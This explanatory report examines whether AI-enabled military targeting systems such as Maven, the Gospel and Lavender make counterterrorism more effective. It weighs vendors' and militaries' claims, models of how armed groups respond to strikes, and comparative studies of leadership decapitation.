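# Does AI-enabled targeting improve counterterrorism? How to evaluate the claims

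## What is claimed for AI-enabled targeting, and what would have to be shown

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to detect, identify, rank or propose people, vehicles or buildings as targets, with humans approving the strikes. The United States and Israel use it against armed groups that they class as terrorist. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that American forces took their first such tools to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Israel's military says it first used one of its own tools in operations in 2021, in Gaza.

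Since the early 2000s, before they adopted these tools, both countries have tried to weaken such groups by killing their members from the air, and often by leadership decapitation, which means killing or capturing a group's leader or senior commanders. Armed forces and their suppliers now say that AI finds targets faster and strikes them more accurately, and that this makes campaigns more effective. Measuring how quickly and accurately a military staff works cannot establish that effect, because effectiveness depends on what happens afterwards to the armed group and the people who live around it.

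### The targeting cycle

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the six steps that American forces also use: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means working out an object's exact coordinates and confirming its status, and "target" means choosing the weapon. A slightly different list of find, identify, approve, strike and assess is more useful for judging AI, because it separates identification from the human decision.

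Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The most straightforward use of machine learning in targeting is to find potential targets in such video. A computer-vision model scans the video and puts a yellow box around each one.

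**Identify.** Someone then has to determine who or what has been detected. A model can learn to recognise a pickup truck from the air, but finding out whether the driver belongs to an armed group usually takes phone records, informants and weeks of surveillance. Software helps by cross-referencing these sources or using them to score people and buildings. This step produces a target nomination, which is a proposal by an analyst or a system that a person or object be considered for attack.

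A commander decides whether to approve a strike under rules of engagement, which are orders specifying who may be attacked, with what certainty and on whose approval. AI can summarise the file or check the map for nearby schools, but it cannot make a cautious government less cautious. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired American general David Deptula recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for one target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He attributed the delay to the restrictions on them, some of which required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. Faster image analysis would have shortened that delay very little.

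**Strike.** Software ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and passes the order on.

**Assess.** The same cameras show whether the weapon hit. They show a collapsed building quite well and the people under it hardly at all.

How much the saved minutes matter depends on the target. U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, where staff plan the attack in advance, from dynamic targeting, where the target has only just appeared. Speed matters little against a bunker that will still be there tomorrow, but it can decide whether there is a strike at all when a commander has stopped at a house for twenty minutes.

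### Maven, the Gospel and Lavender

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, initially to spot potential terrorist targets in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. It gathers sensor feeds, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and lets a user go from a detection to a strike order on the same screen.

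Israel's Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines surveillance data from many sources to suggest which buildings and other structures may have a military use. The Israeli military's public account of its tools (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026) says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

Lavender deals with people, and accounts of it conflict. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that it gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for suspected membership of an armed group, and that officers set the threshold above which a person can become a target. The IDF says that Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives or a sufficient basis for a strike.

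The dispute is partly about what kind of tool Lavender is. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and puts Lavender in the second group. The military's description would put it in the first. The paper also points out that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes, but that a mistaken nomination comes closer to the point at which someone is killed. If Human Rights Watch is right about the technique, the software learns from people whom the military already suspects and looks for others with similar traits, which might include shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone. A high score would then measure a person's resemblance to known suspects rather than record anything the person has done.

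### The case for AI, and what each claim measures

The strongest case for AI-enabled targeting is roughly that it lets a force hit an armed group faster than the group recovers. Armed groups survive by hiding among civilians, moving often and replacing their losses. With AI, a small staff can search all the force's data and act while the information is fresh. It can also check more carefully for civilians, because checking takes less work. The argument is reasonable, and the problem it starts from is real. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time just getting the data together.

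The best-known claims are about tempo, the number of targets found, approved or struck in a given time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Tempo also depends on how many aircraft and bombs a force has and on how much its government has decided to bomb, so the total cannot be credited to software alone. Proponents also disagree on the size of the gain. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, claims more than twice as many strikes per day as in earlier conflicts of this scale. Neither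 comparison comes with a worked-out baseline.

Claims about time are vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not identify the systems. His remark is about how long some data-processing tasks take. The time that matters for a moving target runs from first detection to impact, and it includes the human decision and the weapon's flight.

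Another claim is that AI saves labour. An Israeli official told CTech, a business news site, that AI tools now coordinate hundreds of operations at once and replace planning tasks that would have needed large teams. CSIS cites American exercises in which a very small cell matched a very large one. Both claims concern how many people are needed for a given output. The effect on accuracy depends on what the army does with the spare analysts. It could have them double-check nominations or send them home.

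A senior Israeli officer said in ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* that the pace, scope and precision of strikes in Iran and Lebanon would have been impossible without AI-enabled tools. "Precision" can mean how close a weapon lands to its aim point, which depends mostly on guidance. It can also mean identification precision, the share of nominated targets that are what the analyst or system took them for, which can be low even when weapons land where they were aimed.

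The claim that AI spares civilians matters most morally but has the least measurement behind it. Stanley's statement that teams of humans and machines would "drastically reduce the errors", quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, describes an aim. The IDF says its tools lower the risk of errors but gives no rate. Palantir has a more concrete check, which searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. But it can find only the civilian sites in the lists that the user has loaded, and the standard no-strike list can be out of date. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but this Pentagon figure is another measure of time, not of harm to civilians.

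In heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that no operation has both destroyed the adversary and kept innocent deaths to a minimum without software, and that his company is "in every single one of those fights". Even if its software is used in every fight, that doesn't support his case, because it was then also used in the fights that went badly.

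Most of these figures also come from a war against a state, and results from that kind of war do not necessarily apply to counterterrorism. The early targets in Iran included missile sites, ships and air defences, which can be recognised by their appearance, but membership of an armed group is not visible from the air. Deptula raises the reverse problem when he doubts that tools built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China.

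### From a detection to a political result

For AI to improve counterterrorism, more accurate detection has to lead to more correct target nominations, then to better strikes, greater losses for the group, less violence, and a better political outcome. An improvement at any of these steps can fail to produce one at the next.

The first claims to examine concern detection and nomination. Shabibi recounts that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's detection was correct in that the vehicle was there. The survivor says that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

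When a system screens a whole population, its identification precision also depends on the base rate, the share of that population that really belongs to the group. If the base rate is low, even a system with low error rates can flag more non-members than members. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, of whom 20,000 are members, a system that flags 90 percent of members and 5 percent of everyone else would flag 18,000 members and 49,000 non-members. Its identification precision would be 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27 percent. Analysts can weed out the false matches if they have the time and inclination, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this harder. Linking several models together also makes it harder, since each passes its flaws on to the next, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues in Democracy Now!'s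 *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*.

A correct nomination may not lead to a strike, because a commander refuses or no aircraft is free. It may also lead to a late strike, after the target has left and a family has moved in. A strike on the right person may do the group little harm if he was a driver whom it replaces within a week. How much the attacker gains from a death depends on the group's organizational resilience, which is its ability to replace people it loses and keep operating.

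Even real losses to a group may not reduce violence. The group may have too few people left to mount attacks, or a more reckless successor may mount more of them. The strike may also cause blowback, meaning violence, recruitment or hostility against those who carried it out or their allies. Violence can also fall without any political change, with the group still governing its territory and waiting. Civilian harm occurs from the first strike onwards and needs to be counted separately, whatever happens to the group.

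### What it takes to show a cause

In March 2026 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the war began and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. These figures measure violence, which is much more relevant to an evaluation than the number of targets, but they do not show what effect AI had.

These claims lack a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the strikes or without the AI system. Someone who takes a tablet for a headache and feels better two hours later can't tell whether the tablet worked or the headache was ending anyway. Similarly, Iran might have fired fewer missiles in the second week regardless, because it had used up the ones within reach or was saving the rest.

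A confounder is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. If a café switches to better coffee in the week that an office block opens across the road, the new office workers could explain a rise in sales. In Iran, AI targeting was introduced alongside thousands of bombs, so the scale of the bombing could explain results credited to the AI.

One remedy is a natural experiment, in which chance decides who is exposed to a strike or policy. When a popular school fills its places by lottery, the children who lose the draw resemble those who win it, so later differences between them probably come from the school. Similarly, in war, chance sometimes decides whether a bomb kills the leader it was aimed at.

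When chance only partly determines exposure to strikes, researchers can use an instrumental variable, a source of chance variation that affects strikes but should affect later violence only through them. Suppose a gym sends free passes to members whose membership numbers end in 7, and those members go once more a week than the others and sleep ten minutes longer a night. If the pass can affect sleep only by getting people to the gym, one extra weekly visit adds ten minutes of sleep a night. Cloud that grounds drones might serve as an instrument for strikes, but bad weather may also keep fighters at home, and researchers would then attribute the weather's direct effect on violence to the strikes.

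### Do strikes work, and does AI make them work better?

Whether strikes work and whether AI improves them are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Answering the first requires comparing places or groups that suffered strikes to similar ones that did not. Answering the second requires comparing strikes planned with AI to strikes planned by analysts without it, under the same rules of engagement and with the same weapons.

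The effect of a campaign is the number of strikes times the average effect of each. Suppose that without AI a force carries out 100 strikes, each of which prevents one attack. With AI it carries out 300, but it has run through the important targets, so the average strike prevents only a fifth of an attack. The number of strikes triples, but the number of attacks prevented falls from 100 to 60. If the average strike causes more violence than it prevents, a faster system makes matters worse even when every identification is correct. Strikes may also achieve little today because so many hit the wrong people, in which case better identification could make them much more effective.

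In the second comparison, the effect of AI is hard to isolate because armies seldom change one thing at a time. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI tools to generate new targets once its pre-war list had run out. Over the same period, it reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept to kill a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A before-and-after count of deaths would measure the combined effect of the software and the looser rule.

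## What theory predicts when strikes become faster or more numerous

Since the early 2000s, economists and political scientists have modelled how armed groups, and the people they live among, respond to counterterrorism. They were studying arrests, assassinations and drones rather than AI, but most of their models include some measure of how much force a government uses and so can predict the effect of using more. The predictions differ, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about where new members come from and what leaders do for the group.

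### The group as a stock of people

The simplest models track how a group grows through recruitment and shrinks through deaths, arrests and desertions. *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model* (Gutfraind 2008) divides members into leaders (L) and foot soldiers (F) and defines the group's strength as S = mL + F, where m is greater than 1 because a leader contributes more than a foot soldier. Foot soldiers become leaders as they gain experience. New foot soldiers join in proportion to S because a strong group carries out successful attacks, which attract recruits. A fixed fraction of members leaves, and the government removes a fixed number.

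Recruitment therefore grows with the group while removals do not, so there is a sharp threshold size above which a group grows despite the strikes and below which it collapses. In a simplified version with a single pool of members and invented numbers, a group of 1,000 would grow by 2 percent a month, or 20 people at first, without strikes. If strikes remove 15 people a month, it keeps growing. If they remove 25, it shrinks, recruits fewer people because it is smaller, and disappears in just under seven years. If they remove 40, it disappears in about three years.

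This threshold supports the case for faster targeting, because a modest increase in the rate of strikes can cause the collapse of a group that would otherwise have survived. But a force that triples its removals from 5 a month to 15 is still below the threshold and only slows the group's growth. The threshold also depends on the assumption that strikes don't affect recruitment, which Gutfraind calls a significant simplification.

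Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005), in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, dropped that assumption. They used a stock model, in which the rate of suicide bombings depends on how many people are available to plan and carry them out, and fitted it to three years of data from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Bombings increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003, while Israel was killing and arresting suspects. According to the fitted model, the killings drew in enough recruits to raise the rate of bombing, and the decline was due more to preventive arrests. Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal got a similar result in *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (2006), using a different family of models on monthly data.

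The model estimates the number of these recruits from later bombings, not from a direct count, so a burst of revenge attacks by existing members could look much like recruitment.

### When strikes bring in recruits

Rosendorff and Sandler (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, include recruitment in a game between a government and a terrorist group. The government first decides how aggressively to pursue the group, and the group then chooses between ordinary and spectacular attacks. Aggressive measures weaken the group but also create grievances that widen its pool of supporters, so a government that goes too far can provoke a spectacular attack.

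In this model, a government tends to go too far when it perceives a high loss from terrorism and when each additional measure has a low cost. AI-enabled targeting is meant to reduce that cost, at least in staff time. The model also allows the group to move its spectacular attacks abroad, to softer targets. The government then ignores the part of the damage that other countries suffer.

Strikes are not necessarily a mistake just because they increase recruitment. Jacobson and Kaplan (2007), in *Suicide Bombings and Targeted Killings in (Counter-) Terror Games*, find that a government trying to minimise civilian casualties can rationally order targeted killings even after counting the later attacks they motivate. In the same model, if killings were extremely effective at preventing attacks, the group would avoid provoking them and the government would not carry them out. A very effective system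 might therefore produce very few strikes, so a figure such as 340 targets a day would not be evidence of effectiveness.

### A break-even calculation

An illustrative calculation can connect tempo to identification precision. Let n be the number of strikes a month and p the share that hit real members of the group. Each correct strike removes one member. Each wrong strike kills somebody else and brings the group b recruits, perhaps the victim's brothers. The group's net monthly loss is then:

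n[p − b(1 − p)]

When p is below b/(1 + b), the group gains more people than it loses, so the strikes backfire. If each wrong strike produces three recruits, the break-even point is 75 percent.

A force that carries out ten strikes a month at 90 percent precision acquires a system that lets it carry out twenty. Its precision falls to 80 percent because it has already struck the people it knew most about. If each accurate strike removes one member of the armed group and each mistaken strike brings in three recruits, the original ten strikes removed nine members and brought in three, for a net loss to the group of six a month. The twenty strikes remove sixteen and bring in twelve, so the group's net loss falls to four.

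If the first ten strikes still hit nine members, the ten added strikes hit only seven, and at 70 percent precision they do more harm than good. A commander who looked only at the average would miss this, because 80 percent precision across all twenty strikes is still above the break-even point.

The result depends heavily on b, as the net monthly losses below show.

| Recruits per wrong strike (b) | Break-even precision | Ten strikes at 90% | Twenty strikes at 80% |
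|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 67% | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 4 | −4 |

Even if precision falls, doubling the tempo helps as long as b is below about 2.3. If precision stays at 90 percent, it helps in every row, because the net loss doubles. If the system also raised precision to 95 percent, twenty strikes with b = 3 would remove a net 16. The calculation is therefore an argument against accepting lower precision to raise the tempo, not against AI as such. A force makes that trade if it lowers the score at which a person becomes a target in order to get more names.

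The table counts only the group's members. In every row, wrong strikes rise from one to four a month, including the rows where doubling the tempo weakens the group.

The weakest assumption is that recruits come from wrong strikes. Kaplan and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the deaths of suspected terrorists were associated with recruitment but the deaths of Palestinian civilians were not. If each correct strike brings in c recruits and wrong strikes bring in none, the group's net loss becomes np(1 − c). When c is greater than 1, every correct strike enlarges the group, so better identification makes it grow faster. Three years of data from one conflict can't establish that killing civilians does the attacker no harm, and there are good reasons to doubt it. But given this finding, we can't assume that precision will prevent blowback.

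### Further down the target list

The calculation also treats all members as equally valuable, but a faster campaign soon runs out of important members to hit. Let v be the value of the average member hit, measured in new recruits. The net loss becomes n[pv − b(1 − p)], and the break-even precision becomes b/(v + b).

With b still at 3, a strike on a bomb-maker worth ten recruits breaks even at a precision of 23 percent. The figure is 75 percent for an ordinary fighter worth one recruit and 86 percent for a lookout worth half a recruit. A campaign therefore needs higher precision as it moves to less valuable targets, but it probably has less information about them. Software that looks for people who resemble known members is likely to find mostly ordinary members, because there are more of them.

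Killing leaders alone may not be enough to destroy a group. Gutfraind proves that in his model a group collapses if its strength and its pool of foot soldiers decline at the same time, but a simultaneous decline in strength and leaders is often temporary. A group that starts with many experienced people and few followers can lose most of its leaders, recruit widely, and then grow again with less skilled members. He thinks al-Qaeda followed roughly this path after 2001. If so, counting dead commanders would have suggested progress at first, even though the group later regrew.

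### Leaders who restrain their own side

Stock models treat a leader as a particularly valuable fighter, while principal-agent models, which come from economics, treat him as a manager (the principal) who delegates work to subordinates (the agents). The agents may want something different from the principal, and he cannot fully supervise them. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, applies this model to armed groups and argues that the agents often want more violence than the leader does.

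He gives several reasons. People who are good at violence tend to favour it. Operatives in hiding see less of the political damage that an attack does, and isolated cells can come to value action for its own sake. In 2005 senior leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, or people would start fighting the group in the streets. Discipline is also hard to impose on armed men. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that his commander, unlike an admiral, had to worry about being shot by one of his own men.

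Leaders can keep control by giving orders and punishing disobedience, but both expose them to their enemies. A formal version in Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, has a direct implication for tempo. An operative is to carry out two attacks, and the leader wants the first to hit a target that the operative would not have chosen. If the operative disobeys, he gets the satisfaction of hitting his own preferred target, worth t, but suffers a punishment r and loses the second attack. If he obeys, he gets nothing now but can choose his own target next time, which is worth δt. The discount δ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the danger from the government rises. He obeys if:

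r ≥ (1 − δ)t

If t is 10, r is 4 and δ is 0.7, he gains 3 and loses 4 by disobeying, so he follows orders. If more frequent strikes lower δ to 0.5, his gain rises to 5 and he disobeys. A subordinate who doesn't expect to live until the next operation has little reason to please his leader. More frequent strikes can therefore weaken a leader's control without killing the leader.

Surveillance can have a similar effect by making it dangerous to send messages, but the predicted effect depends on leaders' priorities. In Shapiro's 2008 model, when pressure falls mainly on communication, leaders who care most about attacks succeeding communicate less, while those who care more about hitting the right target may communicate more despite the risk.

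Abrahms and Potter's *Explaining Terrorism* argues that groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians, because low-level members have stronger incentives to do so, and applies this argument to leadership decapitation. Its case study is the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group whose junior members turned to attacks on civilians during the second intifada when pressure on its leaders left them free to act. Such attacks tend to make governments less willing to make concessions, and Abrahms's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) uses weak leadership to explain why groups carry them out anyway.

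These predictions assume that the leader is more moderate than his subordinates, which isn't always true. Hamas leaders in Amman at one point authorised attacks while the political leadership in Gaza wanted to lie low. Killing a leader who orders violence should reduce it, at least if his successor is less willing to order it. Each further killing may also change the group's behaviour less. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, reasons that the first killing should damage control the most, because later leaders know about the drones and can hide more carefully.

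### Substitution and signalling

A group can also carry out more attacks because it has become weaker. In the capacity models that Rigterink reviews, attacks require money, labour and leadership, so losing a leader normally means fewer attacks. But large attacks need more of these resources than small ones. If strikes remove the planners needed for large attacks, the group may switch to small ones, and the number of attacks may rise while the damage falls. An analyst who counted only attacks would conclude that the strikes had failed.

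In signalling models, the government doesn't know after a leader's death whether the group can or will carry on, so the group has a reason to demonstrate that it can. It should therefore attack soon, hit difficult targets such as soldiers, and claim responsibility. The more prominent the leader, the stronger the demonstration needs to be. Violence after a strike would then be a poor guide to the group's long-term prospects, and more frequent strikes would give the group more occasions for such violence.

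### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid killing answer most of this by arguing that theories of blowback assume a group has time to respond. An article in Middle East Quarterly argues that Israel's targeted killings had a cumulative effect, in that constant losses left organisations in disarray and successors were slow to step forward because they knew they would become targets. American special operations forces in Iraq organised their raids around a similar idea, using what they seized in one raid to launch the next before the network could react.

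The time it takes to replace a commander supports the case for faster strikes up to a point. If a new commander needs a month to become effective and a strike kills him six months after that, his post lacks an effective commander for a seventh of the time. If he lasts only one month once effective, the share is half, and if he lasts a week, it is about four-fifths. Speed therefore matters a great deal, provided the group needs the post and cannot shorten the first month by training deputies in advance. On the principal-agent view, however, nobody in that post restrains the men below while it lacks an effective commander.

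Faster strikes might also work by making a group fear future losses. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, argues that an extended campaign can coerce a group by threatening it with a leadership vacuum that would endanger its cause. But coercion, unlike attrition, requires the group to believe that the strikes will stop if it stops its attacks. A system that keeps naming targets whatever the group does would undermine that belief, unless the government is willing not to strike them.

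In *Mowing the grass*, Gibilisco (2023) asks why a group would rebuild its capacity if it expected the government to destroy it again. In his model, each side has an incentive to keep the other uncertain, so a steady, predictable tempo of strikes may be worth less than an irregular one.

Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, compared the number of successful Israeli targeted killings in one month with the number of suicide attacks that Palestinians attempted in the next, including failed attacks. Attempts rose with the number of killings up to about three a month and then declined. Proponents of faster strikes would expect this pattern, with revenge dominating at a low tempo and incapacitation at a high one.

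But attempts fell below the level for a month with no killings only at about six killings a month, and Israel reached five or more in just four of the 43 months. The fitted curve is a quadratic, so it has to turn somewhere, and its downward bend is less certain than its initial rise. On average, there were more attempts in the months after killings than in the months after none. The study supports the idea that a much higher tempo could work, but it has almost no data at that tempo.

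Weekly figures also provide some support for the other side. Israeli deaths fell in the first week after a successful killing. But Jaeger and Paserman found no clear relationship over four to twelve weeks, and concluded that the Palestinian groups quickly reorganised.

### Telling the models apart

Most of these theories are consistent with a rise in attacks after a strike, so the total number of attacks is a poor test of them. The type and timing of the violence are more informative.

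| Account | What a higher tempo should do | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Weaken the group once removals exceed recruitment | A lasting fall in attacks of all sizes, with posts left vacant |
| Recruitment | Enlarge the group if strikes attract more people than they remove | New members who joined after strikes, and a delayed but lasting rise in attacks |
| Loss of control | Free subordinates from restraint | More attacks on civilians, more unclaimed attacks, infighting and splits, above all in centralised groups |
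| Substitution | Replace large attacks with small ones | More attacks but fewer victims in each, and more failures |
| Signalling | Provoke demonstrations of strength | Prompt, claimed attacks on hard targets, especially after a prominent leader's death |

Loss of control and substitution both imply more attacks on civilians, who are easy and tempting targets. Unclaimed attacks would point to loss of control, because a leader who cannot stop an attack may still disown it. Signalling is nearly impossible to distinguish from revenge, since an angry group would also attack promptly and take credit. Rigterink's test compares drone strikes that killed leaders in Pakistan with strikes that missed them, and the results favour loss of control over the alternatives.

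Testing the effect of tempo is even harder. If violence rises after strikes double, the cause might be the faster pace, lower precision, or the lower rank of the people targeted. To separate these, evaluators need to know, for each added strike, who the attacker thought the target was and who actually died.

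## Comparisons across armed groups that lost leaders

One way to test these theories is to compare groups that lost leaders with groups that did not, using every known case from several decades. Two political scientists who have done much of this work disagree. In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), Jordan finds that armed groups usually survive the loss of leaders and that the most active ones attack more afterwards. In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price finds that the loss makes a group several times more likely to end.

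Earlier studies used small and sometimes odd samples. One that Price reviews covered nineteen organisations between 1750 and 2004, including the Mormon Church.

### Two researchers, three datasets

Jordan's first dataset, for her 2009 article "When Heads Roll", covered 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004, according to *Rethinking the rolling heads* in the University of Chicago Magazine. Price writes that she counted an incident as a success only if the group collapsed within two years. She also compared groups that had lost a leader with groups that had not. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of the groups that had not lost a leader collapsed, a higher rate than among those that had. Killing or arresting a leader might therefore keep a group going that would otherwise have dissolved.

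Price studies 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. To be included, a group generally needed at least four attacks, one of them fatal. This excludes groups like the German one whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at a ministry. Price dates each group from its first attack to its last, and considers it to have ended once two years pass without another attack. The data include 204 killings or captures of top leaders.

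He uses survival analysis, which estimates a group's chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. Groups that had lost a leader were estimated to be between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end in a given year as comparable groups that had not. This figure, called a hazard ratio, varied with whether he assumed that the effect of losing a leader lasted for one year, two years or the rest of the group's life.

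Jordan's book is the largest of these studies, and it again finds no significant effect on survival.

| | Jordan's 2009 article | Price | Jordan's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 incidents | 204 losses of a top leader, among 207 groups | 1,276 incidents, among about 180 groups |
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1970–2008 | 1970–2016 |
| Main outcome | Collapse within two years | Years until the group ends | Survival, and the number and lethality of attacks |
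| Result | Groups that lost leaders collapsed less often than others | Groups that lost leaders were 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end | No significant effect on survival, and more attacks by the most active groups |

Price and Jordan also count different people as leaders. Price includes only the person or people at the very top, while Jordan's book, *Leadership Decapitation*, also includes the commanders below them. Jordan's results suggest that this difference matters. Miller (2023) notes in a review of the book that removing the top leader reduced attacks more than removing someone from the next tier, so a dataset with many deputies will tend to show a weaker effect.

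### Two years, a lifetime or a count of attacks

Whether killing a leader counts as a success can depend on which outcome is measured. Suppose a group's leader is killed in its fifth year. The group doubles its attacks for a year in revenge, then collapses in its ninth year, when it would otherwise have lasted sixteen years. An analyst who counted attacks in the first year after the killing would conclude that it backfired. One who checked whether the group collapsed within two years would conclude that it failed. One who measured the group's lifespan would consider it a considerable success, because it shortened that lifespan by seven years.

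Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, only 40 (about 30 percent) ended within two years. Price argues that this two-year test is too strict, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because patients feel terrible in the first weeks. Jordan (2012), reviewing his paper in *Article Review 15*, asks about the other 70 percent. She points out that if a group ends ten years after its leader's death, something else may well have ended it.

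Neither of them accounts for how many groups would have ended within two years anyway. Price estimates that the average group lasts about 16 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, roughly 12 percent of groups would end in any two-year period. The 30 percent figure makes decapitation look slightly better than it should, because some groups lost several leaders and so had several chances to end soon after a loss. About 20 percent of all 204 losses were followed by the group's end within two years. That is still above 12 percent, so even the two-year test offers Price some support, though this calculation is rough and cannot show that the losses caused the endings.

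A more basic problem with counting attacks is that the records are poor. Price avoided this measure partly because 36 percent of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use, have no known perpetrator. Jordan's book relies on that database for al-Qaeda in Iraq and attributes five attacks to the group in 2006. In the roundtable on her book that Tankel introduces in *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the Islamic State, replies that American forces came close to ceding all of Anbar province to the group late that year. His collection holds 1,104 media statements from the group in 2006, over 90 percent of which claim at least one attack, so the true number of attacks was probably in the thousands. Whiteside accepts Jordan's general conclusion, but researchers cannot use attack counts this far off to judge whether a particular killing made the group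 more or less active.

Lifespan depends on the same records, but gaps in them affect it less, since a group needs only one recorded attack every two years to count as active. However, lifespan ignores how much harm a group does. It counts as a failure for the government if a group survives but carries out a tenth as many attacks as before, and as a success if a group dissolves and its angriest members start a worse one.

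### Which groups lose their leaders

Governments pursue the groups that worry them most, which tend to be large. Large groups have more commanders to lose, and enemies of older groups have had more time to find one. Large, old groups are also harder to destroy because they have money, recruits and deputies.

Counting each incident as a separate case distorts the results when a few groups account for most of the incidents. Most of the incidents in Jordan's book happened to nine groups. Hamas accounts for 81 and al-Qaeda and its affiliates for 288, together more than a quarter of the total. If nine out of ten groups collapse when they lose their first leader and the tenth survives 81 losses, decapitation succeeds against nine of the ten groups but in only nine of the 90 incidents.

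Differences in how long groups last create a similar distortion, even when each group is counted once. Suppose that losing a leader had no effect on a group's survival, and that every group had a 10 percent chance of losing one each year. A group that lasted three years would have a 27 percent chance of having lost a leader by the end, and a group that lasted twenty years would have an 88 percent chance. The groups that had lost leaders would mostly be the longer-lived ones, so an analyst who ignored this would wrongly conclude that losing a leader helps a group last longer. The comparison behind the 70 percent figure could contain this error. Groups that never lost a leader also have no date from which to count two years, so their rate of collapse can't be a two-year rate. Survival analysis largely avoids the distortion because it counts a group among those that haven't lost a leader until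 the year it loses one.

In Price's data, however, small groups were more likely to lose a top leader at some point. The following percentages come from his counts.

| Members | Groups | Share that lost a top leader | Share of those that had ended by 2008 | Share of the others that had ended by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 48 | 77% | 97% | 73% |
| 100–999 | 87 | 72% | 62% | 54% |
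| 1,000–10,000 | 52 | 48% | 56% | 48% |
| More than 10,000 | 20 | 30% | 67% | 71% |
| All | 207 | 63% | 71% | 58% |

Big groups suffer more attacks on their leadership in total, but they are better at keeping their top leader alive and free. In this dataset, that makes decapitation look more effective than it is, because small groups lose their leaders more often and also end more often whether or not they lose them. Comparing only groups of similar size reduces the overall gap from 13 percentage points to about 10. The gap disappears among the largest groups, but only six of those lost a leader, so this is weak evidence. Price tested the effect of size formally and found no significant difference in how groups responded, whereas Jordan finds that larger groups are more resilient.

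A harder problem is that a government may find a leader because his group is already falling apart. For example, its members may have started to inform on each other, or it may no longer be able to pay for safe houses. If the group ends soon after his capture, the capture can look like the cause when it was a result of the group's decline. Price tries to rule this out by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since those deaths should be unrelated to how the group was doing. Groups that lost leaders in this way were 2.5 times more likely to end than others.

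This check is clever, but it rests on only 11 to 16 cases, depending on which of his counts one uses, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The ratio is also lower than any of his main estimates for killing and capture. This may be because a leader with cancer has time to prepare a successor. It could also be because part of the apparent effect of killing and capture arises from governments catching the leaders of groups that were already failing.

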